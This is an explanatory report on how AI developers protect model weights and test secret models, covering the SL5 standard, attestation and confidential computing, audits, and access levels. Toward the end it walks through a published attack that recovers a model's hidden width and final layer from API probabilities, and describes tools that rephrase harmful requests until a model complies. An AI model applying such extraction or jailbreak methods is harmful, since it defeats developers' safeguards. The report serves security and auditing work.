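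In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic presents this work as a way to protect the integrity of its outputs. It might also help against a thief who disguises pieces of the weights as ordinary answers. A limit on output volume can slow this kind of theft but cannot detect it.

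### The SL5 standard

The most detailed public design for these defences is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. It describes what a developer would need to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's five security levels. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document. Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, because the group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

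The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building or site. Only tested and signed programs can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. Hardware caps the data leaving the enclave, and anything too large for the cap must be moved on encrypted disks. The authors acknowledge that this limit could rule out training one model across several distant sites. Staff enter through double doors, and at least two authorised people have to be present. Metal shielding around the racks blocks radio signals that might reveal what the chips are doing.

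Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a supplement to SP 800-53, NIST's public catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. The draft fills in some and leaves the rest to each developer, so the design is public but the developer's settings are private.

| Defence | What the draft specifies | What each organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
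| Limit on outgoing data | A cap in hardware for every Weight Enclave | The rate, and how often to test for leaks |
| Approval by two people | At least one person from the most heavily vetted tier of staff for operations on weights | Which commands need approval |
| Approved software | Only tested, signed programs may run | The list of programs, and how often to review it |
| Tamper protection | Coverage of every place on the chip where sensitive data is unencrypted | How to detect tampering, and whether to erase data in response |
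| Checks on incoming data | A separate holding area, automated screening and human review of suspicious items | The detection thresholds |

An intelligence agency can learn from the draft how a developer might arrange its defences. An attacker with the resources assumed in the draft would probably learn this anyway, and would still lack the private column of the table. Publication also helps because many of the measures depend on other companies. A chip maker has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developing them takes years. If the specification is public, chip makers and data centre builders can start building to it without waiting for each developer to negotiate in secret.

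The authors also publish the draft's weaknesses. They say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for some protections and that commercial chipmakers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. They doubt whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. The group has yet to work out how a developer should choose the outgoing rate, which is a private setting. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the authors ask whether that would provide meaningful assurance. No developer has publicly shown that the full design works, so for now it is a proposal that outsiders can criticise.

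### A hardware module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose going further and building a "secure weight module", a specialised tamper-resistant device to protect weights from theft and misuse. Its hardware would enforce a minimal interface through which the surrounding computer could run the model but not retrieve the weights. This differs from a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area within a processor that also does other work. Gekker and colleagues list the two as separate priorities, and their experts ranked trusted execution environments fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth.

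A small interface would suit publication because outsiders could examine every command it accepts, though they would also have to examine combinations of commands. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations to extract data. Researchers found a similar weakness in the processors that protected cash machine PINs by using permitted commands in unexpected sequences. Model extraction would remain possible even with a perfect interface.

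The case for secrecy is stronger for physical protections. Someone who knows where the sensors are may be able to drill around them, and the developer cannot move the sensors in a finished device. Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology because of its sensitivity, although he wants agencies to license or release what they can. The design would probably stay secret longer than the cipher in the MIFARE Classic card did. Researchers could buy that card and take it apart, but few outsiders could obtain a module that existed only in a handful of guarded data centres. The manufacturer's staff would still know the design, so a developer could not safely assume that no state had learned it.

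### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a proprietary model on computers they control, for example because their government requires data to stay in the country. A developer that agrees to this can no longer rely on its own buildings and networks to protect the model's weights. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing for AI, released an open standard for this situation. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the standard consists of a preliminary specification, a Python software kit and a public set of tests.

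Under the standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, the developer sets the conditions in which a machine may decrypt the weights. The weights travel in encrypted form, and a separate service called a key broker holds back the decryption key. The exchange has four steps:

1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, a value that it can use only once.
2. The machine's main processor, and its AI chip if the conditions require it, produce an attestation, a signed hardware statement. It ties the challenge to a fingerprint of the running program and to a temporary key for the delivery.
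3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the statement is fresh.
4. If everything matches the conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The developer can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, although this would not recover weights that someone had already extracted.

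Publishing this procedure gives away very little, because its security depends on the decryption key and on the private keys inside the chips. A developer might still want to keep its own conditions confidential, since an attacker could use a list of approved chips and software versions to decide what to buy and study.

The evidence that the standard works is limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on protected AMD and Intel servers. Its public demonstration runs the broker and the model's program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 public tests pass, but they check the logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Pogorelec observes that a developer would need a separate test on the actual machine. The broker also cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from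 one made by an attacker who had extracted the chip's key. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges them.

### What publication can give away

Exposing settings and network layout is the most obvious risk. Engineers who remove the main settings file before publishing a tool can still leave the same details elsewhere. An example file may contain real machine names, a test may include the actual alarm threshold, and old versions of the code may preserve both. A list of exceptions is especially useful to a thief because it shows where a defence does not apply.

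A published standard can also draw attention to gaps between what a developer promises and what it does. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its scaling policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop any sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A foreign agency could take the change as a hint to recruit such a person, though it would probably have considered that anyway, and Anthropic still requires a second person to approve access to the weights. Publishing the exclusion also let customers and critics see the limits of Anthropic's promise.

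Publishing a specific gap that is still open is more dangerous than publishing a general exclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a flaw that a few contractors used to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outsider in April 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights. Had this account appeared while the route was open, attackers could have used it as instructions. Anthropic disclosed the flaw after fixing it, when other developers could learn from the mistake and attackers could no longer use it.

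Published code can also expose algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The experts in their study rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. If a company published internal code by mistake, an attacker would not need these methods to get the insights in it. Safety documents can contain the same details, and Anthropic says it will redact its published risk reports to protect sensitive information such as its training methods.

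Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, to go with RAND's five levels for weights. A developer that thinks thieves are more interested in its weights can aim for, say, the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights. No developer can ignore weight security, because stolen weights reveal some of the techniques behind them. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people and machines hold all of it. The lower levels mostly involve ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated offices, limits on researchers' travel and conversations, and possibly government help. These judgements come from experts and published research, not from a record of actual thefts.

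Compartmentalisation makes an open-source release harder. Someone has to check the code for secret insights before publication, and that person can recognise only the insights they know about. A careful review may therefore spread secrets to more employees. Open participation adds to the problem, because engineers on a public project regularly discuss bugs and design choices with outsiders. Formal labels on sensitive information, which RAND's scheme introduces at the third level, would help reviewers exclude the riskiest files. A program that only counts outgoing bytes may contain no secret insights.

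### Public code with private configuration

Developers can avoid many of these leaks by publishing a reference implementation (a working version of a tool that anyone can run) and keeping their own configuration private. For the traffic cap, they would publish the code, with tests that use random numbers in place of weights. The settings file, including any exceptions to the cap, would stay private.

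*Tessera* (2026) is a published hardware design for delivering protected weights to AI chips in devices outside data centres. Anyone can study the architecture, but each manufacturer has to install a secret identity key in every device and make sure that only genuine software starts up. The paper states that the design does not yet detect altered weights, and that another program on the same device might use the timing of memory traffic to work out which weights the chip is reading. Reviewers can work on both problems without anyone's keys.

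The drawback of private configuration is that outsiders cannot check it. RAND counts incorrect configuration among the ways to bypass a security system, and even the best public code will not help a developer that sets the limit 100 times too high. Some organisations will also leave the published example settings in place, so an attacker can guess them. A developer can reduce these risks by hiring a few outside auditors to examine the real settings, or by publishing a program that tests a configuration for common mistakes.

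The approach works less well when a security tool is part of the code that trains or serves the model. Nevo says that leading AI developers can have billions of lines of code, and a tool developed inside such a system may not run without the rest of it. For example, a traffic monitor for a training cluster may need to know how often the machines exchange updates and how large the updates are. Those figures could reveal how the developer divides the work between its chips, which is an algorithmic insight.

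The methods Thiergart and colleagues suggest for preventing harmful combinations of operations have the same difficulty. One is to let the chip run operations only in an approved order. That order follows the steps of the model's calculation, so publishing it would reveal much of the architecture, which the Google DeepMind paper says developers should protect along with the weights. Another is to merge several operations into one program and verify that it cannot leak data. These programs often contain the techniques that make a model fast and cheap to run, and a reviewer would need to read the programs to repeat the verification.

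A developer can sometimes rewrite a tool to separate it from internal systems. If it publishes the new version but keeps running the old one, outsiders will find bugs in code that doesn't protect the weights, and the two versions will drift apart. The developer gains more by running the published program and connecting it to internal systems through a small private adapter. This is realistic for approval systems, traffic caps and key brokers, which need little information about the model. For a tool that checks the order of operations, the developer could publish the checking program and keep the approved orders private. Outsiders could then confirm that the program enforces whatever order it receives, but not that the order is safe.

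## Running inspectable code on secret weights

Publishing a defence's code doesn't show that the developer is running it. Outsiders can read the source code of a traffic cap and still not know whether the machines next to the weights run that program, an older version or something else. Confidential computing can provide that evidence. The developer runs its software in a trusted execution environment, and attestation gives outsiders a signed record of which software is inside.

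### How a protected machine receives the weights

The process relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes, that a program calculates from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A proprietary model can start on a protected machine in three steps:

1. The processor measures the software. It hashes each program before loading it and combines the result with the total so far: new total = H(old total, H(program)), where H is the hash function. The final number depends on every program and on the order of loading.
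2. The processor signs the measurement. As in the Weight Custody Manifest, a key service checks that the signed statement is genuine, fresh and matches a published value, and then releases the key to the weights.
3. The protected software decrypts the weights inside its own memory, which the processor hides from the operating system and from the cloud company's administrators.

Omitting one check can make the others ineffective. The post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a flaw that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. The signed statements did not include a fresh challenge, so an attacker who had once extracted a key from a machine could have reused the old statement indefinitely. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

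If the hardware works as intended, each party learns only part of what happens.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which software is running on the machine | Users' requests, if the design hides them |
| Cloud company | The size and timing of encrypted traffic | Weights, requests and answers |
| User | Which software will handle the request | Weights |
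| Outside verifier | Whether the measurement matches the published value | Weights, requests and answers |

A developer can include a hash of the weights in the measurement at little risk, although a public hash would let rivals see when the model changes and let someone check whether a supposedly stolen copy is genuine. A hash of a short text, such as a system prompt, is more revealing because anyone can hash guesses until one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to the text before hashing it.

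### Source code, reproducible builds and release logs

A valid measurement gives an outsider only the hash of a program. To find out what the program does, the outsider needs its source code and a way to confirm that this source produced the program with that hash. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for instance because their tools insert the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and the same hash.

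Trail of Bits rated Meta's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because changing a single instruction could be enough to create a backdoor. Meta later made partial progress, but according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Meta nor Apple had fully reproducible builds in late 2025. Researchers can study a compiled program without its source, but they work more slowly and can miss a well-hidden change.

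A public log of releases also guards against a company that lets researchers approve one version of its software and then runs a special version for a single customer. If users' devices connected only to machines whose measurements were in the log, and the company could add entries but not remove them, it would have to list the special version where anyone could notice it. The company could still release bad software, but there would be a permanent record of the release.

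*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting the code that runs the model into a public, open-source image and keeping only the weights confidential. This suits a model such as Meta's Llama, whose code is already public. But a developer with secret inference code would give away some of its algorithmic insights by publishing it.

A developer that wants to keep its inference code secret could publish only the outer layers, which start the machine, handle the keys and control outgoing data. It could then load the inference code as a private program inside a sandbox. Outsiders could confirm that the private program has no way to send weights or users' requests elsewhere, without learning what makes it fast. They could not check whether it alters the model's answers.

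### What Apple publishes and withholds

Apple runs the most fully documented service of this kind. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design of the service, which has the same name and answers AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The user's device checks each server's certificate and compares the server's measurement with a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete the request after answering. An outside company relays the traffic and hides the sender's network address, which makes it hard for an attacker who controls one server to direct a particular person's requests to it.

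In October 2024 Apple opened the service to outside researchers. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. The company offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

| Part of the service | What outsiders can get | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | An append-only log covering all code on the servers | Nothing |
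| Compiled software | Every production release, including low-level firmware | Immediate access, since Apple allows itself up to 90 days |
| Source code | Selected security components, such as those that create and check attestations | Most of the source, and a fully reproducible build as of late 2025 |
| Models | Demonstration models for use with the research tools | The weights that Apple uses in production |

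Apple's licence limits what people may do with the published source code, so it is not open source in the usual sense. Apple also has to log a measurement of the software before users' devices will trust it, but can publish the software itself up to 90 days later. Until then, people may be sending requests to programs that nobody outside Apple has examined. Even so, Apple has released nearly all the compiled software around a proprietary model without releasing the model.

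Outsiders also have to trust Apple's control of the hardware. In the original service, Apple designs the chips and issues their certificates, so it could certify a key created outside any genuine chip, and the user's device would accept it. Apple photographs the components of each server during manufacture, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. A report from Apple (2026) also includes an examination by the accountants Ernst & Young of the company's controls over setting up the servers, covering the year to April 2026. These measures would make it harder to issue a false certificate unnoticed, but the public cannot repeat them.

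Apple has since reduced its reliance on a single manufacturer. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must trace back to at least two independent companies, so that no single dishonest chip maker could forge it. An append-only ledger also lists every Google machine in the service.

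Apple promises to publish all the software for these machines too, and Google Cloud says the two companies have built an open-source version of the layer beneath the protected software so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple says it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. Apple keeps control of the software even though another company owns the building. A developer renting computers for a secret model would want the same arrangement.

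### Google's service and Anthropic's design

Google relies more on private review. Its service runs Gemini models on chips that Google designs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains how the parts of the service check each other. Google publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles any requests. At launch, outsiders could check whether Google had announced a program, but not what the program did. The servers compare attestations with internal values, and Google said at launch that it planned wider outside inspection.

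Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine parts of its Private AI Compute service that the public could not inspect. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review, which took ten consultants a total of 100 working days and included reading source code. The consultants did not examine the phone apps that use the service or the AMD-based platform that protects part of it. The problems they found included a timing weakness that could, under particular conditions, reveal who had sent a request. They rated it hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match requests to senders.

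The consultants concluded that the service protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google acting as an organisation. Google could make its central authorisation system approve an altered server that copied requests elsewhere. The consultants considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips can always add a way to extract data.

Google let a few experts read its source code, but their findings apply only to the versions they saw. Apple lets anyone examine every release but keeps most of the source private. A developer could combine the two approaches by paying reviewers to read the private source of each new version, rebuild the program and confirm that its hash appears in the public log.

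Apple and Google built their services mainly to protect users' data. In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design that is also meant to protect the model's weights. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the protected environment, so a thief has to break the same defences that protect users' requests. Readers cannot tell from a design document which of Anthropic's machines follow it.

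Other developers can build on public code instead of writing their own. InfoQ (2025) mentions OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private AI services, and Google's service uses an open-source library to set up its encrypted connections.

A developer that cannot read its users' requests also has more trouble noticing misuse. Google runs safety checks on its models' answers within protected servers. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even it can't read them, but it intends to let automated systems refer serious cases to a small team of people. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* objects that OpenAI could later widen the criteria for referral, and proposes that such services publish verifiable counts of how often staff see a conversation. Publishing the code that decides which cases to refer would answer the objection better, but it would also let people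 learn what to avoid writing.

### Open designs for the signing chip

Attestation starts with a small circuit, called the root of trust, that holds the signing key and takes the first measurement. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) explains that the device has a unique built-in key pair, for which its vendor issues a certificate. Companies have usually kept the design of this circuit secret, but two projects publish theirs. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, developed by the non-profit company lowRISC with Google and other partners. Caliptra, begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open-source block that chip makers can build into a larger processor, where it measures the first software to load and signs the result.

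These designs are suitable for publication because each chip has its own secret key, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Competing companies also need to check each other's attestations, which is easier if they share a design.

Even with an open root of trust, most of the processor remains closed. The circuits that encrypt memory and isolate programs belong to the surrounding chip, and their designs are proprietary. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that reconstructing how NVIDIA's protection works took much time and turned up little public documentation, and it expresses doubt that open hardware will arrive soon. Customers also cannot easily confirm that a factory followed the published design. A manufacturer could add a hidden circuit or certify false keys, and reading the public files would not reveal either.

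### A secret test on a secret model

Attestation can also help two parties who don't trust each other. Suppose that an auditor has written questions to find out whether a proprietary model gives dangerous answers. If he sends the questions to the developer, the developer could train the model to pass. If the developer sends him the weights, he could copy them or lose them to a thief. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in which neither has to hand anything over:

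1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that will ask and score them.
2. A protected machine starts from a public software image and attests to it. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and program. Only the protected machine can decrypt them.
4. The program tests the model inside a sandbox, and a single overall score leaves the machine.
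5. The machine signs a record that links the score to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and a public log stores it.

The developer could still test a harmless model and then serve a different one to customers. To prevent this, the machine that serves customers hashes the weights it has loaded and stops if the hash differs from the one in the audit record. Each customer gets a signed statement linking the model, its score, the request and the answer. The audit covers only the exact weights tested, so a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a new audit each time. The record would also have to cover the system prompt and any filters, because developers can change a model's behaviour by rewriting the prompt or removing a filter.

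A dishonest auditor could try to leak information through the score. He could not steal the model this way, because copying one terabyte of weights through a four-byte score would take 250 billion audits. He might still learn a few facts about the model, which is one reason to have someone else read the test program before it runs.

The team tried the method on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, running it on Amazon's protected machines with 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The machines had no GPU, so the team used a compressed copy of the model.

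| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected machine, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary GPU, full-precision model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

A test that used 200,000 tokens would cost $11.60 and take 30 hours on the protected machine, compared with 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU. Protection about doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest of the 48-fold difference in cost. An auditor with a few hundred handwritten questions could accept that cost and running time. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of around five times on GPUs that support confidential computing, but had not built that version.

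Testing a compressed copy also weakens the evidence. The prototype can attest that a copy came from a particular original, but the copy scored lower on the knowledge test, so the two may differ in how often they give dangerous answers. The score comparison is imperfect because the GPU version also allowed longer inputs.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to hide the model and the scoring rules so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed its stated procedure. Under this design, which nobody has yet built, the agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, rules and instructions before the evaluation. The protected machine then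 produces a signed record for each proposal, with hashes of the original file, the text the model read and the resulting report.

An appeals board could use the record to confirm that the agency had evaluated the right file with the approved model and had not changed the report afterwards, but it would learn nothing about how the scoring rules worked. Bicakci points out that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it alone maintained the list of approved hashes, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. The same problem would arise if an AI developer alone decided which version of a safety test counted.

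### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that particular software started on a particular kind of chip, but the software may still be badly written or unfair. If the grant agency's scoring rules favoured famous universities, its scores would be biased even though every record would be valid. Publishing the source code helps because reviewers can look for such faults.

This approach also requires trusting the chip makers, because a signature forged with a manufacturer's genuine key would pass every check. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor might be able to forge one. An auditor could repeat a test on chips from several makers and compare the results, but Schnabl and colleagues note that each additional chip would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, and a single broken chip could leak them. Apple's requirement for two independent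 companies on the same machine avoids that trade-off but makes the system more complicated.

In 2025, researchers broke the protection in NVIDIA, AMD and Intel products with physical attacks that used less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Most physical attacks fall outside what the manufacturers claim to protect against. The prototype relies on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers, so these results weaken the case for using it on machines that an untrusted party controls. The risk is lower for a developer that keeps protected machines in its own guarded building than for one that ships encrypted weights to customers.

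Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory even when it works as designed. It encrypts data travelling to the chip and controls which programs can read the memory, but encrypting the weights there would slow every calculation. The researchers' software scatters the weights around the memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They publish the method but keep the map of each machine's layout secret, like the key to a cipher. They describe the aim as making theft harder, since anyone who obtained the map could put the weights back in order.

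Some developers try to protect only part of the calculation and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that some of these designs fail to keep the weights secret.

AI agents raise a further problem because they use tools and store information across several machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that protecting one component does not protect the others. A customer might have good evidence about the machine running the model but none about the database the agent searches.

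### The cost of protection on current chips

Confidential computing adds much less delay on a GPU that supports it than on the processors in the audit prototype. Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 10 to 20 per cent extra delay, and say this is partly why most AI services run without the protection. Google Cloud advertises "minimal performance impact" for its protected GPU machines. The delay varies with the model, the length of the input and how often the machine has to restart and attest, so a developer would have to measure it on its own system.

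Large models also need many GPUs at once. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of protection across several GPUs as a limitation of the technology. A year later, Jain and colleagues described encrypted links between GPUs in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. NVIDIA says Apple's expanded service uses protected Blackwell chips. Every machine that handles the weights has to support the protection, because one unprotected machine would expose its part of the model.

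### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, so it cannot switch to other weights later without detection. When the model answers a question, the developer calculates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation. The proving software can be completely open because its security does not depend on hiding how it works.

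The obstacle is the computation needed to create a proof. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, could prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, its developers reported in 2024. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a 500-question test would take about five days, and a model with a trillion parameters is about 77 times larger than the one tested. In April 2026 Bicakci judged that such proofs still took too much computation for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters. A developer could instead prove a small random sample of its answers, provided that it could not predict which ones the auditor would choose.

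Zero-knowledge proofs also protect only one side's secrets. The developer needs to see the question to run the model and prove that the answer came from it, so an auditor would have to reveal the test. And because the developer runs the model on ordinary machines, a proof doesn't stop someone who breaks into them from stealing the weights. Attested hardware can hide both the questions and the weights, as long as nobody breaks the chip's security.

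Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, could hide the auditor's questions without a trusted chip. Forough and colleagues estimate that it and related methods require 100 to 10,000 times as much computation. At those rates, the 17-minute GPU test would take between 28 hours and nearly four months.

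## Testing tools and the access they need

For most tests of a proprietary model, a tester sends questions through the API, the same interface that paying customers use, and scores the answers. This allows the testing program to be public while the weights stay on the developer's servers, without cryptography or special chips. Testing a model's internals requires more access, and some forms of access let an outsider work out part of what the developer keeps secret.

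### From test case to report

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model answers questions about network security. With Inspect, the framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, the work has four steps:

1. The tester writes a file of test cases. Each contains a question and a target, such as the correct answer or a description of a good one.
2. Inspect sends each question to the model's API, using the tester's access key. The tester can add instructions, allow several attempts or give the model tools inside a sandbox.
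3. A scorer compares each answer with its target, either by looking for an exact match or by asking a second model to grade it.
4. Inspect saves every question, answer and score in a log and calculates the totals. If the model gets 150 of 200 questions right, the result is 75 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points.

To test another company's model, the tester changes one name in the command. Inspect's code contains nothing about how either model works.

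Other open-source tools automate more of the attack. NVIDIA's garak has a library of ready-made attacks. It sends each one several times, because a model may refuse once and comply the next time, and counts how often the model fails. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that testers can combine into their own attacks. A tester can give it a harmful request, have it translate or encode the wording, and let another model rephrase the request over many turns until the target complies or the attempts run out.

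Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a scenario in ordinary language, such as an AI assistant that comes across evidence of fraud. One model simulates the user and the results of any tools the assistant tries to use. Another model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. The release included 111 scenarios, and Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models from several companies.

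The code of these tools reveals nothing about the models they test. The sensitive parts are the access key, any questions that should stay private, and the transcripts, which may contain dangerous answers. Developers also have a reason to compare their tests. Anthropic, which tested OpenAI's models in 2025, said that simulated scenarios involve so many design choices that no single team could explore them all.

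Testers using a public tool may still need help from the developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent's results also depend on the software that gives it tools and manages its work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex software and let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post METR published.

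### Four degrees of access

Access to a model ranges from seeing only its text answers, the weakest useful form, to having its weights, the strongest. Access to token probabilities or the model's internal activity falls in between.

| What the tester gets | Tests it permits | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Question sets, and attacks written by people or other models | Behaviour that a rival can train on, and sometimes the system prompt |
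| Token probabilities | Attacks guided by small changes in probability, and measurements of the model's confidence | The model's width and its last layer |
| Activations and gradients | Calculated searches for inputs that cause failures, and studies of what the model represents | Parts of the architecture, and whole layers if enough data comes out |
| Weights | All of these, plus any retraining or alteration | The complete model |

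A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every token it might write next. These probabilities help an attacker who can't make progress using the model's text alone. If rewording a prompt raises the chance that the answer begins with "Sure" from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the model still refuses.

Activations are the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer. Gradients measure how much a chosen result would change if one of those numbers, or the input, changed slightly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only text answers can only try examples and look for bias, but access to activations makes it possible to check whether a simple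 classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way.

Activations can also expose the weights that produced them. Much of a model consists of matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Anyone who sees both lists for enough different inputs can solve for the matrix. For a layer that takes 8,192 numbers, this requires 8,192 independent pairs, which a single long document might supply because each token provides one pair. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal data could allow this kind of reconstruction, so a rule against sharing weights is not enough by itself.

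Casper and colleagues matched auditing techniques to the access each one needs. Someone who can run arbitrary methods on a model indirectly can perform every test they list for someone who holds the weights. Holding the weights adds only the ability to copy them. Other questions require access to training data, source code and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

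### How output scores revealed a model's width

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used token probabilities from the public API to recover the hidden width of several OpenAI models, a figure that OpenAI and Google had declined to publish for their models. The hidden width, h, is the length of the list of numbers a model uses to summarise the text so far. It tends to rise with the total number of parameters.

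In its last step, a model multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the matrix has V rows and h columns. Here is a toy model with V = 5 and h = 2.

| Token | Weights | Scores for prompt 1, hidden list (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, hidden list (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, hidden list (2, −1) |
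|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An attacker sees the three columns of scores but not the weights or the hidden lists. Although the five numbers in each column could in principle vary independently, the third column is exactly the second minus the first, and any further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is 2, so the attacker learns that h = 2.

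The same scores reveal most of the information in the last layer. The first two columns equal the weight matrix multiplied by a two-by-two grid of numbers. The attacker doesn't know the grid, so he has the weights only in scrambled form, but just four numbers are unknown. For a real model, the unknown grid is h by h.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for the point at which new columns added only noise. For the open model Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, their method gave 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and they concluded that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

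OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the five most likely tokens, rather than raw scores, and let customers add a bias to any token's score. In the toy model, adding 10 to token B for the first prompt raises its score from 2 to 12, while D stays at 4. Converting scores to log-probabilities lowers both by the same amount, so the attacker still sees a difference of 8. Subtracting the added 10 gives −2, the true difference between B and D. The attacker can recover every score relative to D by repeating this for four tokens at a time.

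The researchers attacked five models with OpenAI's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
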